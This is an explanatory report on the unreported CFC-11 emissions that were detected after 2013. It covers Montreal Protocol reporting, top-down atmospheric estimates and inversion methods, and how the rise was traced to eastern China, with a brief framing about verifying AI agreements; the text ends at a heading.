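# The unreported CFC-11 emissions and whether AI agreements could be verified by a comparable physical signal

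## What did the Montreal Protocol control, and how was compliance checked?

CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, is an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect that layer, ended CFC-11 production for general use in developed countries in 1996 and worldwide in 2010. Emissions should have kept falling after that, but in about 2013 they began to rise because of production that no government had reported. Atmospheric scientists published evidence of the rise in May 2018, and a study in May 2019 traced a large part of it to eastern China.

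CFC-11 boils at about 24 °C, close to room temperature. Manufacturers used it as a propellant in spray cans and as a refrigerant, but in later decades they used it mainly to make insulating foam. The liquid evaporates inside the plastic as it sets, forming bubbles, and the gas stays in the bubbles and slows the passage of heat.

CFC-11 hardly reacts with anything in the lower atmosphere. A molecule lasts about 52 years on average, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees its chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the surface from much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues estimated that emissions that year were about 350 gigagrams (Gg; 1 Gg is 1,000 tonnes) in *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), a review that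 the treaty's members requested. The United States and several European countries then banned CFC-11 from spray cans, and emissions dropped below 300 Gg a year around 1980. By 1987, growing use in foam and refrigeration had brought them back to about 350 Gg.

### What the treaty limits

The Protocol limits how much of a chemical each country produces and consumes. It sets no limit on how much CFC-11 escapes into the air. Both of the limited quantities have technical meanings, which Article 1 of the treaty defines in the text that the Ozone Secretariat, its administrative office at the United Nations, publishes:

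- Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock
- Consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol subtracts from a country's production any gas that is destroyed or used as feedstock, meaning used up in making another chemical. If a country makes 100 tonnes of a controlled gas, destroys 5 tonnes and uses 80 tonnes as feedstock, its production under the treaty is 15 tonnes. If it also imports 10 tonnes and exports 5, its consumption is 20 tonnes, whether or not anyone in the country has used the gas yet. The Secretariat multiplies each chemical's tonnage by a factor for the harm it does to ozone and adds up the results for each group of chemicals. CFC-11 shares its group, and therefore its limit, with four other CFCs.

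Article 2A first required developed countries to hold production and consumption at about their 1986 level, then to cut both by 75% from 1994 and to zero from 1996. Countries could still agree to exempt uses that they considered essential, and producers in developed countries could make a shrinking quantity for developing countries' basic needs until 2010. The Ozone Secretariat's phase-out schedule gave developing countries more time, with a freeze in July 1999 at their 1995–97 average, cuts of 50% in 2005 and 85% in 2007, and zero from 1 January 2010. From that date, no country was permitted any new CFC-11 for blowing foam.

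This report uses "controlled stage" to mean the step in a supply chain that an agreement limits. For CFC-11, the controlled stage is making the chemical and trading it. For an AI agreement, it might be making chips or running very large computations. Controlling CFC-11 at the factory is practical because a modest number of chemical plants can supply the foam and cooling equipment that end up in millions of buildings, but the gas does its damage at a later step, often after decades.

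Under Article 1, the treaty also does not count any controlled substance that is already inside a manufactured product, so a foam panel containing CFC-11 adds nothing to the consumption of the country that imports it. The CFC-11 should have been counted when a plant made it. If it was missed then, it will not be counted once it is in the foam.

CFC-11 that has been produced but not yet released into the air is called the bank. Most of it is in insulating foam, with the rest in old equipment, stockpiles and landfills. Chipperfield and colleagues cite one estimate of up to 1,475 Gg for 2018 and another of 900 to 2,300 Gg, neither of which allows for unreported production. At 1,475 Gg, a leak of only 1% a year would release nearly 15 Gg annually without anyone breaking the treaty. Some emissions were therefore expected after 2010, in declining amounts, and did not by themselves prove a violation.

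### Compliance on paper

Article 7 requires each country to report to the Secretariat how much of every controlled substance it produced, used as feedstock, destroyed, imported and exported each year. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's reporting instructions, countries enter gross amounts and the Secretariat deducts what was used as feedstock or destroyed. The treaty's members use the resulting totals to judge whether a country has kept within its limits.

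This reporting system works well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) records that every country has reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and that 197 of 198 have reported for 2024. When eight countries left cells blank on their 2024 forms, the Secretariat asked what the blanks meant, and all eight answered. The reports for 2013 to 2018 are also all in, but none of them includes the CFC-11 that somebody was making in those years.

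The Secretariat works from the forms that governments submit. Its staff can find a missing form, an arithmetical error or a declared figure above the limit, but they cannot tell whether a reported zero is true. If a government conceals a plant or does not know that it exists, its form looks the same as an accurate form from a country with no plant.

The handling of suspected breaches has the same weakness. The Secretariat's 2026 report lists eight cases, left over from the previous year's review, in which a country's declared consumption for 2024 seemed to exceed its limit. Five ended when the country corrected its own data. Mozambique, for instance, lowered its figure for hydrofluorocarbons, a later family of refrigerants that the treaty also covers, from about 1.18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to about 652,000, just under its limit of 655,000. There is no reason to think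 the correction was dishonest, but both the figure that opened the case and the one that closed it came from Mozambique.

Trade gives more scope for checking, because two governments handle each shipment. Article 4B requires every country to license imports and exports of controlled substances, including used and recycled material. Discrepancies can then be found by comparing the importer's figures with the exporter's, provided that both countries name their partner. Naming the source of an import is voluntary. In 2013, when CFC-11 emissions began to rise, importing countries named the source for only 28% by weight of all the controlled substances they brought in. By 2024 the share had reached 72%. Even if import and export records matched perfectly, they would leave a large gap, because Article 4B does not require countries to license production. A plant that sells CFC-11 to foam makers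 in its own country creates no trade record to compare.

Feedstock, meaning chemicals that a factory converts into something else, makes the reported figures even harder to interpret. The 1987 treaty did not let countries deduct feedstock from their production figures. The members added that deduction at their first meeting, through UNEP's *Decision I/12B* (1989), and Article 1 now includes it. They did so because feedstock never reaches the ozone layer, apart from leaks, which experts in the 1990s put at about 0.5% of production. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the usual loss at 3.6%. They also found that feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although the experts had expected it to decline.

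Countries still lawfully produce large quantities of phased-out chemicals. Six countries reported making about 179,000 tonnes of CFCs from CFC-11's group in 2024, nearly all of it as feedstock. Little of this is likely to be CFC-11, because Reimann and colleagues' map of present-day feedstock processes includes CFC-113 but not CFC-11. But since some CFC production is lawful, an inspector who found a working CFC plant would not necessarily have found a violation.

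Carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, poses a more direct problem. It is also a controlled substance, and countries reported making about 353,000 tonnes of it in 2024, again mostly for feedstock. Article 7 requires countries to report how much of a chemical was used as feedstock, but not what it was made into. A firm that turned carbon tetrachloride into illegal CFC-11 could therefore truthfully tell its government that it had used the carbon tetrachloride as feedstock.

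The treaty also does not provide for inspectors who could visit a country uninvited. Annex IV sets out the procedure for suspected non-compliance, which starts only when someone already has grounds for suspicion. A country with doubts about another can write to the Secretariat with supporting information, or the Secretariat can raise questions itself. The country in question normally has three months to reply. The matter then goes to the Implementation Committee, ten countries that the members elect, which seeks an "amicable solution" and makes recommendations. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

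### Estimates from records and estimates from air

There are two ways to estimate a gas's emissions. A bottom-up estimate starts from reported production. The analyst divides this among uses such as foam and refrigeration, then assumes a leak rate for each stage of a product's life, from manufacture to disposal. For CFC-11, this method gave expected emissions of less than 20 Gg in 2019. The method leaves out any unreported production, and errors in the assumed leak rates lead to errors in the estimate.

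A top-down estimate infers emissions from measurements of the air. Scientists measure the concentration of the gas, which for CFC-11 is given in parts per trillion (ppt), or molecules of the gas per 10<sup>12</sup> molecules of air. In 2019 the average near the surface was about 226 ppt. From the change in concentration and the rate at which the atmosphere destroys the gas, scientists calculate how much was emitted. The estimate includes both declared and undeclared sources, but a global average cannot show who released the gas, or whether it was newly made or leaked from a forty-year-old refrigerator.

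If a top-down estimate comes out well above a bottom-up one, then either the assumptions about leaks are wrong or the records are incomplete. This comparison makes outcome-based verification possible, which means checking compliance by measuring a physical result of an activity, independently of what the parties report. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) use similar language in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, referring to "observation-based (top-down)" verification of the phase-out of CFC-12, a related gas. The treaty limits CFC-11 production, but the instruments detect emissions, so anyone using atmospheric measurements as evidence has to infer production from emissions.

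No clause of the Protocol made air measurement the official check on production. Article 6 comes closest. It requires the members to assess their control measures at least every four years using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Panels of experts make these assessments, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) describes comparing emissions derived from measurements with those derived from countries' reports. (NOAA is the United States' National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs one of the two global networks that measure CFC-11.) The panels only advise, so a mismatch they find does not change a country's calculated production, which still comes from its own declaration. Annex IV lets the Implementation Committee consider other information about compliance that the Secretariat forwards, so measurements could reach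 it that way, but no rule obliged anyone to collect them for that purpose.

Scientists originally measured CFC-11 in the atmosphere for reasons other than checking compliance with a treaty. NOAA began analysing weekly air samples for it in 1977, and the forerunner of the AGAGE network started in 1978, about a decade before the Montreal Protocol. Both networks placed many of their stations far from industry to capture global averages, so many producing regions had no station close enough to measure their emissions.

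The treaty's members took up atmospheric monitoring only after the CFC-11 finding. The Ozone Secretariat's list of their decisions on the subject begins in 2019. The Secretariat reported that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the members discussed new stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for potential host countries, and adopted no decision.

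## How did air measurements show that CFC-11 emissions were rising?

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. From this they calculated that global emissions were about 13 Gg a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. The slowdown was only about 1 ppt a year, in a concentration of more than 200 ppt, so they also had to show that neither the instruments nor the weather had caused it.

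### The two networks

NOAA and AGAGE have remote stations on coasts, islands, mountains and polar ice. Winds carry CFC-11 around the world long before it breaks down, so measurements at a site far from emission sources give a good estimate of the concentration across a wide band of latitude.

NOAA's *Chlorofluorocarbon-11 (CCl3F)*, a guide to its combined record, lists 15 sites where staff fill flasks with air about once a week, and five where automatic instruments measure CFC-11 every hour. Montzka and colleagues used flasks from 12 sites between Alert, in the Canadian Arctic, and the South Pole. Staff fill the flasks in pairs when the wind blows from a clean direction, and a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyses them. A gas chromatograph there passes each sample through a long tube, where gases travel at different speeds and come out one at a time. Two machines then measure the CFC-11.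 One detects how strongly the gas captures electrons, and the other, a mass spectrometer, breaks its molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass.

Two flasks in a pair typically agree to within 0.25 ppt. Averaging a year of flasks from all the sites reduces the error to between 0.1 and 0.2 ppt on the global annual mean. Montzka and colleagues estimated this error by recalculating the mean many times with randomly chosen sets of sites, so it includes the uncertainty from the choice of sites. An error of that size in the concentration leads to an error of 1.5 to 3 Gg in a year's emissions.

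Averaging does not correct for drift in an instrument's sensitivity, which would look like a real trend. NOAA checks for drift by repeatedly measuring air stored in metal cylinders, whose CFC-11 content should stay the same. In these checks between 2010 and 2017, the mass spectrometer's results were consistent to better than 0.1 ppt and those of the electron-capture instruments to about 0.2 ppt. NOAA also maintains the two calibrations independently, so an error in one should not affect the other.

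The AGAGE network provides an outside check. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) describes its ten main stations and three affiliated ones. Instruments at five of the main stations measure CFC-11 on site 36 times a day, with a precision of 0.2%, or about 0.5 ppt. These frequent measurements detect passing plumes of pollution that weekly flask samples usually miss.

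NOAA and AGAGE compare their results regularly, particularly in American Samoa, where both take measurements. From 2008 to 2012, NOAA's electron-capture instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did, and the gap became negligible only when NOAA revised its calibration in 2016. A difference of 0.2 ppt a year equals about 5 Gg of emissions, more than a third of the rise that Montzka and colleagues later reported. It was therefore important that AGAGE's data also showed the rise. Rigby, a co-author of the paper, wrote after it came out that these data had since supported the result, in a short note titled *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*.

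### From concentrations to emissions

The total mass of CFC-11 in the atmosphere is its burden. Emissions add to the burden, and ultraviolet light in the stratosphere destroys part of it each year. On average, the part destroyed is one divided by the gas's lifetime. Montzka (2020), in *The surprising case of CFC-11*, a talk about the discovery, presents this as a mass balance, which can be rearranged to give emissions:

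emissions = yearly change in burden + (burden ÷ lifetime)

The term in brackets is the amount of CFC-11 destroyed in a year. Without emissions, the burden would fall by that amount. When it falls by less, the difference is the amount emitted.

Using the equation requires converting concentrations into mass. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10<sup>20</sup> moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules). One part per trillion (ppt) of that is 1.77 × 10<sup>8</sup> moles. A mole of CFC-11 weighs about 137 grams, so a concentration of 1 ppt throughout the atmosphere corresponds to about 24 Gg of CFC-11.

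From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by 2.1 ppt a year. That was 0.85% of the total, which implies an average of about 247 ppt. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ppt a year, and Prinn and colleagues give the global average for 2016 as 230 ppt. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, the calculation goes as follows:

| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
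| Burden (concentration × 24) | 5,930 Gg | 5,520 Gg |
| Destroyed each year (burden ÷ 57.5) | 103 Gg | 96 Gg |
| Yearly change in burden | −50 Gg | −24 Gg |
| Yearly emissions | 53 Gg | 72 Gg |

The atmosphere destroyed slightly less CFC-11 in the later period because it contained less. That accounts for 7 Gg of the 26 Gg difference in how fast the burden fell. The other 19 Gg has to come from higher emissions.

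Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg for 2014–2016. (The ± figures are one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within them.) The simple calculation is close for the earlier period but about 5 Gg too high for the later one. One reason is that it assumes all the air in the atmosphere holds as much CFC-11 as the air at the surface. Stratospheric air holds less, because the gas breaks down there, so the calculation overestimates both the burden and the amount destroyed. Also, after the decline at the surface slowed, CFC-11 in the stratosphere kept falling at closer to the old rate for a while, so the total burden fell faster than surface measurements suggest. The rest of the difference arises because the decline was slightly faster over 2014–2016 than in the later window from which the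 1.0 ppt figure comes.

Montzka and colleagues therefore used a model with three boxes, one for the stratosphere and one for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere. They placed 95% of emissions in the northern box. Air passes between the two lower boxes on a timescale of 1.1 years, and between them and the stratosphere on a timescale of two years. CFC-11 breaks down only in the stratospheric box. For each year, the team found the emissions that made the model's surface concentrations match the measured ones. They repeated this with a twelve-box model, which divides the atmosphere into four latitude bands at three heights, and got very similar results.

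| Year | Emissions, three boxes (Gg) | Emissions, twelve boxes (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 51.1 ± 4.7 | 50.9 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 53.2 ± 3.5 | 53.9 | 0.1 |
| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | 64.9 | – |
| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | 67.2 | – |

The largest uncertainty in the level of emissions comes from the lifetime of CFC-11. The best estimate is 52 years, with a plausible range of 43 to 67. Montzka and colleagues used 57.5 because it matched one of the detailed atmospheric models they ran later in the study. In the worked example, changing the lifetime to 52 years raises estimated emissions in both periods by about 10 Gg, to 64 and 82 Gg, but changes the difference between them by less than 1 Gg. Similarly, the whole range from 43 to 67 years contributes only 1.5 Gg to the uncertainty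 in the published rise of 13 ± 5 Gg. Scientists could therefore be more confident that emissions had risen than about their total size.

### Three signs of a rise

As the bank of old CFC-11 shrank, the concentration should have fallen a little faster each year. With no emissions, it would fall by nearly 2% a year. NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet on the paper, gives the expected decline for 2015–2017 as 2.5 ppt a year. The measured decline was 1.1 ppt a year.

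NOAA's on-site instruments and both of its machines for analysing flasks of air recorded the slowdown. According to Montzka's 2020 talk, it appeared at every site, first in the Northern Hemisphere and later in the Southern. A satellite instrument called ACE-FTS, which detects gases by the sunlight they absorb, found a similar slowdown without any air samples. *A recent slowdown in the decline of CFC-11 concentrations* (Sheese, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports that below about 10 km the decline slowed from 2.0 ppt a year in 2004–2012 to 1.2 ppt a year in 2013–2018. Instrument error is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown, but it could mean that more CFC-11 was entering the air or that the stratosphere was removing less of it.

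The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres helps distinguish these possibilities. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air always contains slightly more. After 2012 this difference grew by about 50%, from roughly 2 ppt to roughly 3 ppt. Montzka and colleagues compared the difference with calculated emissions for every year from 1978 to 2016 and found a nearly linear relationship. By 2014–2016 both had returned to about their late-1990s values, as expected if northern emissions had increased.

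Comparing the hemispheres also guards against calibration errors. The same machine analyses flasks from both, so a drift in its sensitivity would raise or lower both sets of results and leave the difference almost unchanged. Slower mixing across the equator could have widened the difference without any extra emissions, but the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Measurements of HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, two refrigerants that also come mainly from the north and would have been affected by slower mixing, show that any change in the mixing time was less than 10%.

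More direct evidence came from the Mauna Loa Observatory, about 3,400 metres up a volcano in Hawaii. In autumn, winds sometimes bring polluted air there from Asia. Flasks filled at those times contain extra HCFC-22, the industrial solvent dichloromethane, and carbon monoxide from burning fuel. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 did not follow the same pattern until after 2012.

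Montzka and colleagues used weather records to trace where the air in particular flasks had been during the previous 30 days. Air that had passed over eastern Asia contained more HCFC-22 in both 2011 and 2016, but more CFC-11 only in 2016. If the winds had just started to bring more Asian air to Hawaii, the other pollutants would have changed as well. The most likely explanation is that someone in or near eastern Asia had started to release more CFC-11. Hawaii is too far away for these measurements to identify the country, and the correlation can't be used to determine total global emissions.

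The three signs share some data, since the same flasks contribute to all of them, but they are independent in that they have different weaknesses. A drifting calibration could make the decline look slower but could not produce the Mauna Loa correlation, and a change in the stratosphere would not put CFC-11 into plumes of industrial pollution. All three signs also disappeared when emissions fell in 2019. The global decline sped up, the difference between the hemispheres shrank to about 2 ppt, and CFC-11 at Mauna Loa stopped varying with the other gases.

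### Could changes in the winds explain it?

The most serious rival explanation was a change in atmospheric circulation. Air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks again. Ultraviolet light destroys some of its CFC-11 on the way, so the returning air dilutes the gas in the lower atmosphere. If less air returns for a few years, the concentration at the surface will fall more slowly, even if emissions stay the same. A model that assumes constant circulation, such as the three-box model, will then calculate a rise in emissions that didn't happen.

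Circulation does vary in this way. Winds high above the equator reverse direction about every 14 months, a cycle called the quasi-biennial oscillation. Ray, Portmann and colleagues, in *The Stratospheric Quasi-Biennial Oscillation Influence on Trace Gases at the Earth's Surface*, examined two- to three-year swings in the growth rate of CFC-11. NOAA's summary of the research describes the oscillation as the main cause of variation in such gases at the surface over periods of one to five years. By 2016 the apparent rise in emissions had lasted only about three years, within that range. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather worldwide, had also occurred in late 2015 and early 2016.

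But in a 2017 talk, *The continued slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated that if emissions had stayed constant, the exchange of air between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere would have had to weaken by about 20%, almost entirely in the Northern Hemisphere. Such a change should also have affected other long-lived gases, but CFC-12 and CFC-113, which also break down in the stratosphere, showed no slowdown of similar size or duration.

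Montzka and colleagues ran a fuller test with two three-dimensional models, which divide the atmosphere into a fine grid and calculate how gases move and react in each part of it. They used three reconstructions of the weather since 2000, and changed the emissions and the winds separately.

When researchers ran a simulation using the emissions estimated by the three-box model, the simulated decline in CFC-11 matched the measurements up to 2012. After that, the simulated concentration fell more slowly than the real one. Most of this mismatch disappeared when they used the 2012 winds for the later years as well. Changes in atmospheric circulation had therefore caused part of the slowdown, and the three-box model had wrongly attributed that part to emissions.

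They then ran the models with the real winds but held emissions at their 2012 level. CFC-11 fell faster after 2012 than measured, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow in any of the runs. The winds therefore could not explain the measurements without some increase in emissions. The simulations were less useful for judging the size of the increase, because with rising emissions the simulated difference between the hemispheres was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the measured one, depending partly on where the modellers placed the emissions.

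Montzka and colleagues concluded that the rise of 13 Gg for 2014–2016 might be overstated by as much as half. Even then, emissions would have risen by 6 or 7 Gg a year, when they should have been falling. Old foam was an unlikely source even for this smaller rise, because its leak rate would have had to increase substantially.

In the 2020 talk, Montzka revised circulation's share of the calculated rise down to less than 10%, a conclusion that was then unpublished. Runs with one of the two original models had exaggerated the effect of circulation. Montzka also pointed out that calculated emissions were still high in 2017, even though the winds had much less influence that year in the 2018 simulations.

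In 2021, scientists from both networks published a corrected history of emissions. They put a smooth series of emissions into two three-dimensional models with realistic winds, then used the three-box method to calculate emissions from the simulated concentrations. Any difference between the calculated emissions and the original series was an error caused by the winds. They subtracted this error from the emissions calculated from real measurements. Corrected emissions averaged 56 Gg a year for 2008–2012 and 69 Gg a year for 2014–2018, a rise of 13 ± 7 Gg a year.

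The match with the original 13 Gg is partly luck, since the two studies compare different years. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the wider margin of ± 7 Gg would by itself leave roughly a 3% chance that emissions had not risen at all. The hemispheric difference and the Mauna Loa correlation strengthen the case because they also indicate a rise. The correction also showed that emissions fell by about 2% a year between 2002 and 2012, whereas the original calculation had shown them as flat. If that decline had continued, emissions in 2014–2018 would have been below 56 Gg, so the excess to be explained was more than 13 Gg a year.

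### Why did it take five years?

The rise began in about 2013, and the paper appeared in May 2018. The three-box estimate for 2013 alone would have given little reason for alarm, because at 58.7 ± 5.3 Gg it was only slightly higher than the 2009 estimate of 57.4 Gg. The 2014 estimate, 68.9 ± 2.3 Gg, was well above every estimate for the previous decade. But the method needs measurements up to the middle of the following year, so nobody could have calculated the 2014 figure this way before mid-2015.

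Montzka, Dutton and colleagues presented the problem at a NOAA meeting in 2016. Their abstract, *On the Uneven Decline of Atmospheric CFC-11*, reports that the decline had slowed from 2.2 to 1.3 ppt a year. Because reported production had been essentially zero since 2007, they wrote that it "seems improbable that this anomaly is due to increased emissions". The scientists were then treating countries' declarations as evidence against increased emissions, which turned out to be the right explanation.

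In the slides for the talk, Montzka and colleagues went further, showing a 50% larger difference between the hemispheres and an apparent rise in emissions of about 18 Gg a year. They thought changes in circulation were unlikely to explain all of it, but had not yet run the three-dimensional simulations that could test this.

In a 2017 abstract for a European conference, *On the unsteady decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues put the rise in emissions at 15 Gg a year, using either the three-box model or a three-dimensional one. They still asked whether emissions were really increasing or whether global models were missing a change in the stratosphere. In a NOAA talk that year, the team compared three-dimensional simulations with constant and with rising emissions, and concluded that both the winds and higher emissions had contributed to the slowdown in CFC-11's decline.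 *Nature* received the team's full paper on 7 November 2017, accepted it on 19 March 2018 and published it online on 16 May.

Of the roughly five years, about three passed before the first talk, a year and a half between that talk and the paper's submission, and six months during review and publication. Much of the initial three-year delay was unavoidable with this method. According to the 2021 corrected history, variations in the winds typically distort the calculated year-to-year change in emissions by about 5 Gg. In one model the distortion reached 16 Gg, more than the whole rise, so these variations could have caused most of the 10 Gg jump between 2013 and 2014.

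Collecting data for several years reduces this problem, because the effects of the winds partly cancel over that time. The two models used for the 2021 correction typically differed by 3.0 Gg in their estimates of the error for a single year, but by only 1.1 Gg for the average error over four or five years. By late 2017 the team had emission estimates for 2014, 2015 and 2016, all well above the old level, and measurements showing that the slow decline in concentration had continued into 2017.

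Some of the later delay looks more avoidable. The scientists had first set out to explain a puzzling trend, and a team that expected illegal production might have started the three-dimensional simulations sooner, though these also needed computing time, expertise and more years of data. The talks in 2016 and 2017 did not include the correlations at Mauna Loa, the evidence least affected by circulation, even though NOAA had been collecting the flask samples throughout.

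Meanwhile, the extra 13 Gg a year from 2014 to 2017 added up to about 52 Gg, nearly a full year of emissions at the earlier rate. A smaller violation would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. If unreported production had added only 3 or 4 Gg a year, the increase would have been no larger than the ordinary error in a single year's estimate, and smaller than the distortion that winds typically cause.

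## How much of the rise was traced to eastern China?

A year after the global rise became public, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced a large part of it to eastern China. The paper estimated that emissions there were 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40–60% of the global rise. The evidence came mainly from two island stations, one South Korean and one Japanese, downwind of China's industrial coast.

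### Why downwind stations can locate a source

By the time CFC-11 reaches a remote station, it has mixed too thoroughly into the air for scientists to tell where it came from. A tonne released in China soon raises the global average by as much as a tonne released in Texas.

Closer to a source, the gas has not yet mixed. Polluted air passes over a station as a plume, raising the concentration above the background for hours or days until the wind changes. Chipperfield and colleagues report that between 2013 and 2017, plumes at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, added as much as 50–70 ppt to a background of about 230 ppt, far more than the global slowdown of about 1 ppt a year. Gosan's instrument takes a reading about every two hours, often enough to catch the plumes.

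The size of the plumes gives a rough history of emissions upwind. At Mace Head, on the west coast of Ireland, they reached about 80 ppt above the background in the early 1990s but only about 10 ppt by 1995, as European countries stopped using CFCs. At Gosan, the plumes stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012 and then grew.

Members of the 2019 team describe their search in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. After the 2018 paper, they looked through records from stations around the world. Most were in North America and Europe, and their data were consistent with falling emissions nearby. But at Gosan and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan, the plumes had been growing since 2013. The evidence had therefore been building up for about five years before anyone used it to look for the source.

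Larger plumes suggest higher emissions somewhere upwind, but do not show how much higher. A small factory nearby can raise the concentration as much as a large one far away, and a change in the wind can make plumes bigger without any change in emissions. Scientists therefore use an inversion, a calculation that finds which pattern of emissions best explains the measurements.

### How an inversion works

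An inversion begins with a transport model, which uses weather records to simulate how wind and turbulence carry a gas. For each measurement, the model releases thousands of imaginary particles at the station and follows them backwards in time. Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022), in *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, tracked 5,000 particles back for 30 days for each air sample. If many particles passed close to the ground in some area, emissions from that area would have affected the sample strongly. The result is a map called a footprint, which shows how sensitive one measurement is to emissions from each place.

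The analysts also estimate the background concentration and subtract it from each measurement, leaving only the contribution of nearby sources. They can then write the problem as a set of linear equations:

y = Hx + error

- y is the list of measurements, in ppt above the background.
- x is the list of unknown emissions, one for each region, in Gg a year.
- H is a table of sensitivities taken from the footprints, with a row for each measurement and a column for each region. Each entry is the number of ppt that 1 Gg a year from that region would add to that measurement.
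- The error covers everything else that affects the measurements, including instrument noise and mistakes in the simulated winds.

Suppose a station lies downwind of two regions, A and B. On Monday the wind comes mostly from A, and on Tuesday mostly from B. Before looking at the measurements, the analysts guess from industrial records that A emits 5 Gg a year and B emits 4. They call this guess the prior.

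| | Sensitivity to A | Sensitivity to B | Predicted from the prior | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 ppt | 22.0 ppt |
| Tuesday | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 ppt | 9.0 ppt |

The prediction for Monday is 2.0 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 ppt, which is 10 ppt too low. Tuesday's is 2.5 ppt too low. An extra 5 Gg a year from A would add 10 ppt on Monday and 2.5 ppt on Tuesday, so the measurements fit if A emits 10 Gg a year and B emits 4.

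This is possible because the wind changes. If air from A and B had arrived in the same proportions on both days, the second measurement would have added no new information, and many different combinations of emissions would have fitted both equally well.

Real measurements never fit exactly, so the analysts look for emissions that come close to the measurements without departing too far from the prior. Hu and colleagues do this by minimising a cost function. In the notation used here, with x<sub>p</sub> for the prior, it is:

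L = ½ (y − Hx)<sup>T</sup> R<sup>−1</sup> (y − Hx) + ½ (x − x<sub>p</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Q<sup>−1</sup> (x − x<sub>p</sub>)

The first term penalizes failing to match the measurements, and the second penalizes changing the prior. R describes the expected errors in the measurements and the transport model, and Q describes the expected errors in the prior. T and −1 denote the transpose and inverse of a matrix. If all the errors are independent, the formula divides each mismatch by its expected error, squares it, adds up the results and halves the total.

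In the example, suppose the expected error is 2 ppt for each measurement and 5 Gg for each region's prior. The best estimates are then 9.7 Gg for A and 4.3 Gg for B. A's estimate moves almost all the way from 5 to 10 Gg because the measurements are much more informative than the prior.

Now suppose that B is so far away that 1 Gg a year from it adds only 0.02 ppt on either day. Even if B emitted 14 Gg instead of 4, the measurements would rise by 0.2 ppt, far less than the expected error. The inversion would therefore leave B's estimate at about 4 Gg. Readers would need to know that this number came from the prior and is almost no evidence of B's real emissions.

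Footprints weaken quickly with distance. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, a station can usually constrain emissions within about 1,000 km. They also say that instrument error is almost negligible compared with the error in the transport model, which is hard to quantify. Running several models and methods on the same data gives some idea of how much the answer depends on the choice of model and method, but it cannot reveal a mistake that they all share.

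### The result from Gosan and Hateruma

Rigby and colleagues used two transport models, each with its own weather data, and four inversion methods run by four research groups. They reported emissions only for places that the two stations could observe well. These were western Japan, the Korean Peninsula and a part of China they called eastern mainland China. This region consists of Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and the provinces of Anhui, Hebei, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong and Zhejiang, and has about 35% of China's population.

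All four groups found that emissions from eastern mainland China rose. Their average estimate more than doubled, from 6.4 ± 1.2 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 ± 1.7 Gg a year in 2014–2017. The increase was largest in and around Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from western Japan and the Korean Peninsula did not rise significantly.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a rise of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg leaves about a 1% chance that emissions did not go up. When the groups later added two more years of data, they widened the margin to ± 4 Gg, which raises that chance to about 4%. To test whether the prior had shaped the answer, they spread the prior emissions evenly over land instead of by population and got consistent results. The stations' average sensitivity to eastern China also changed little between 2008 and 2019, so a lasting shift in the wind probably doesn't explain the larger plumes.

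### A check from Taiwan

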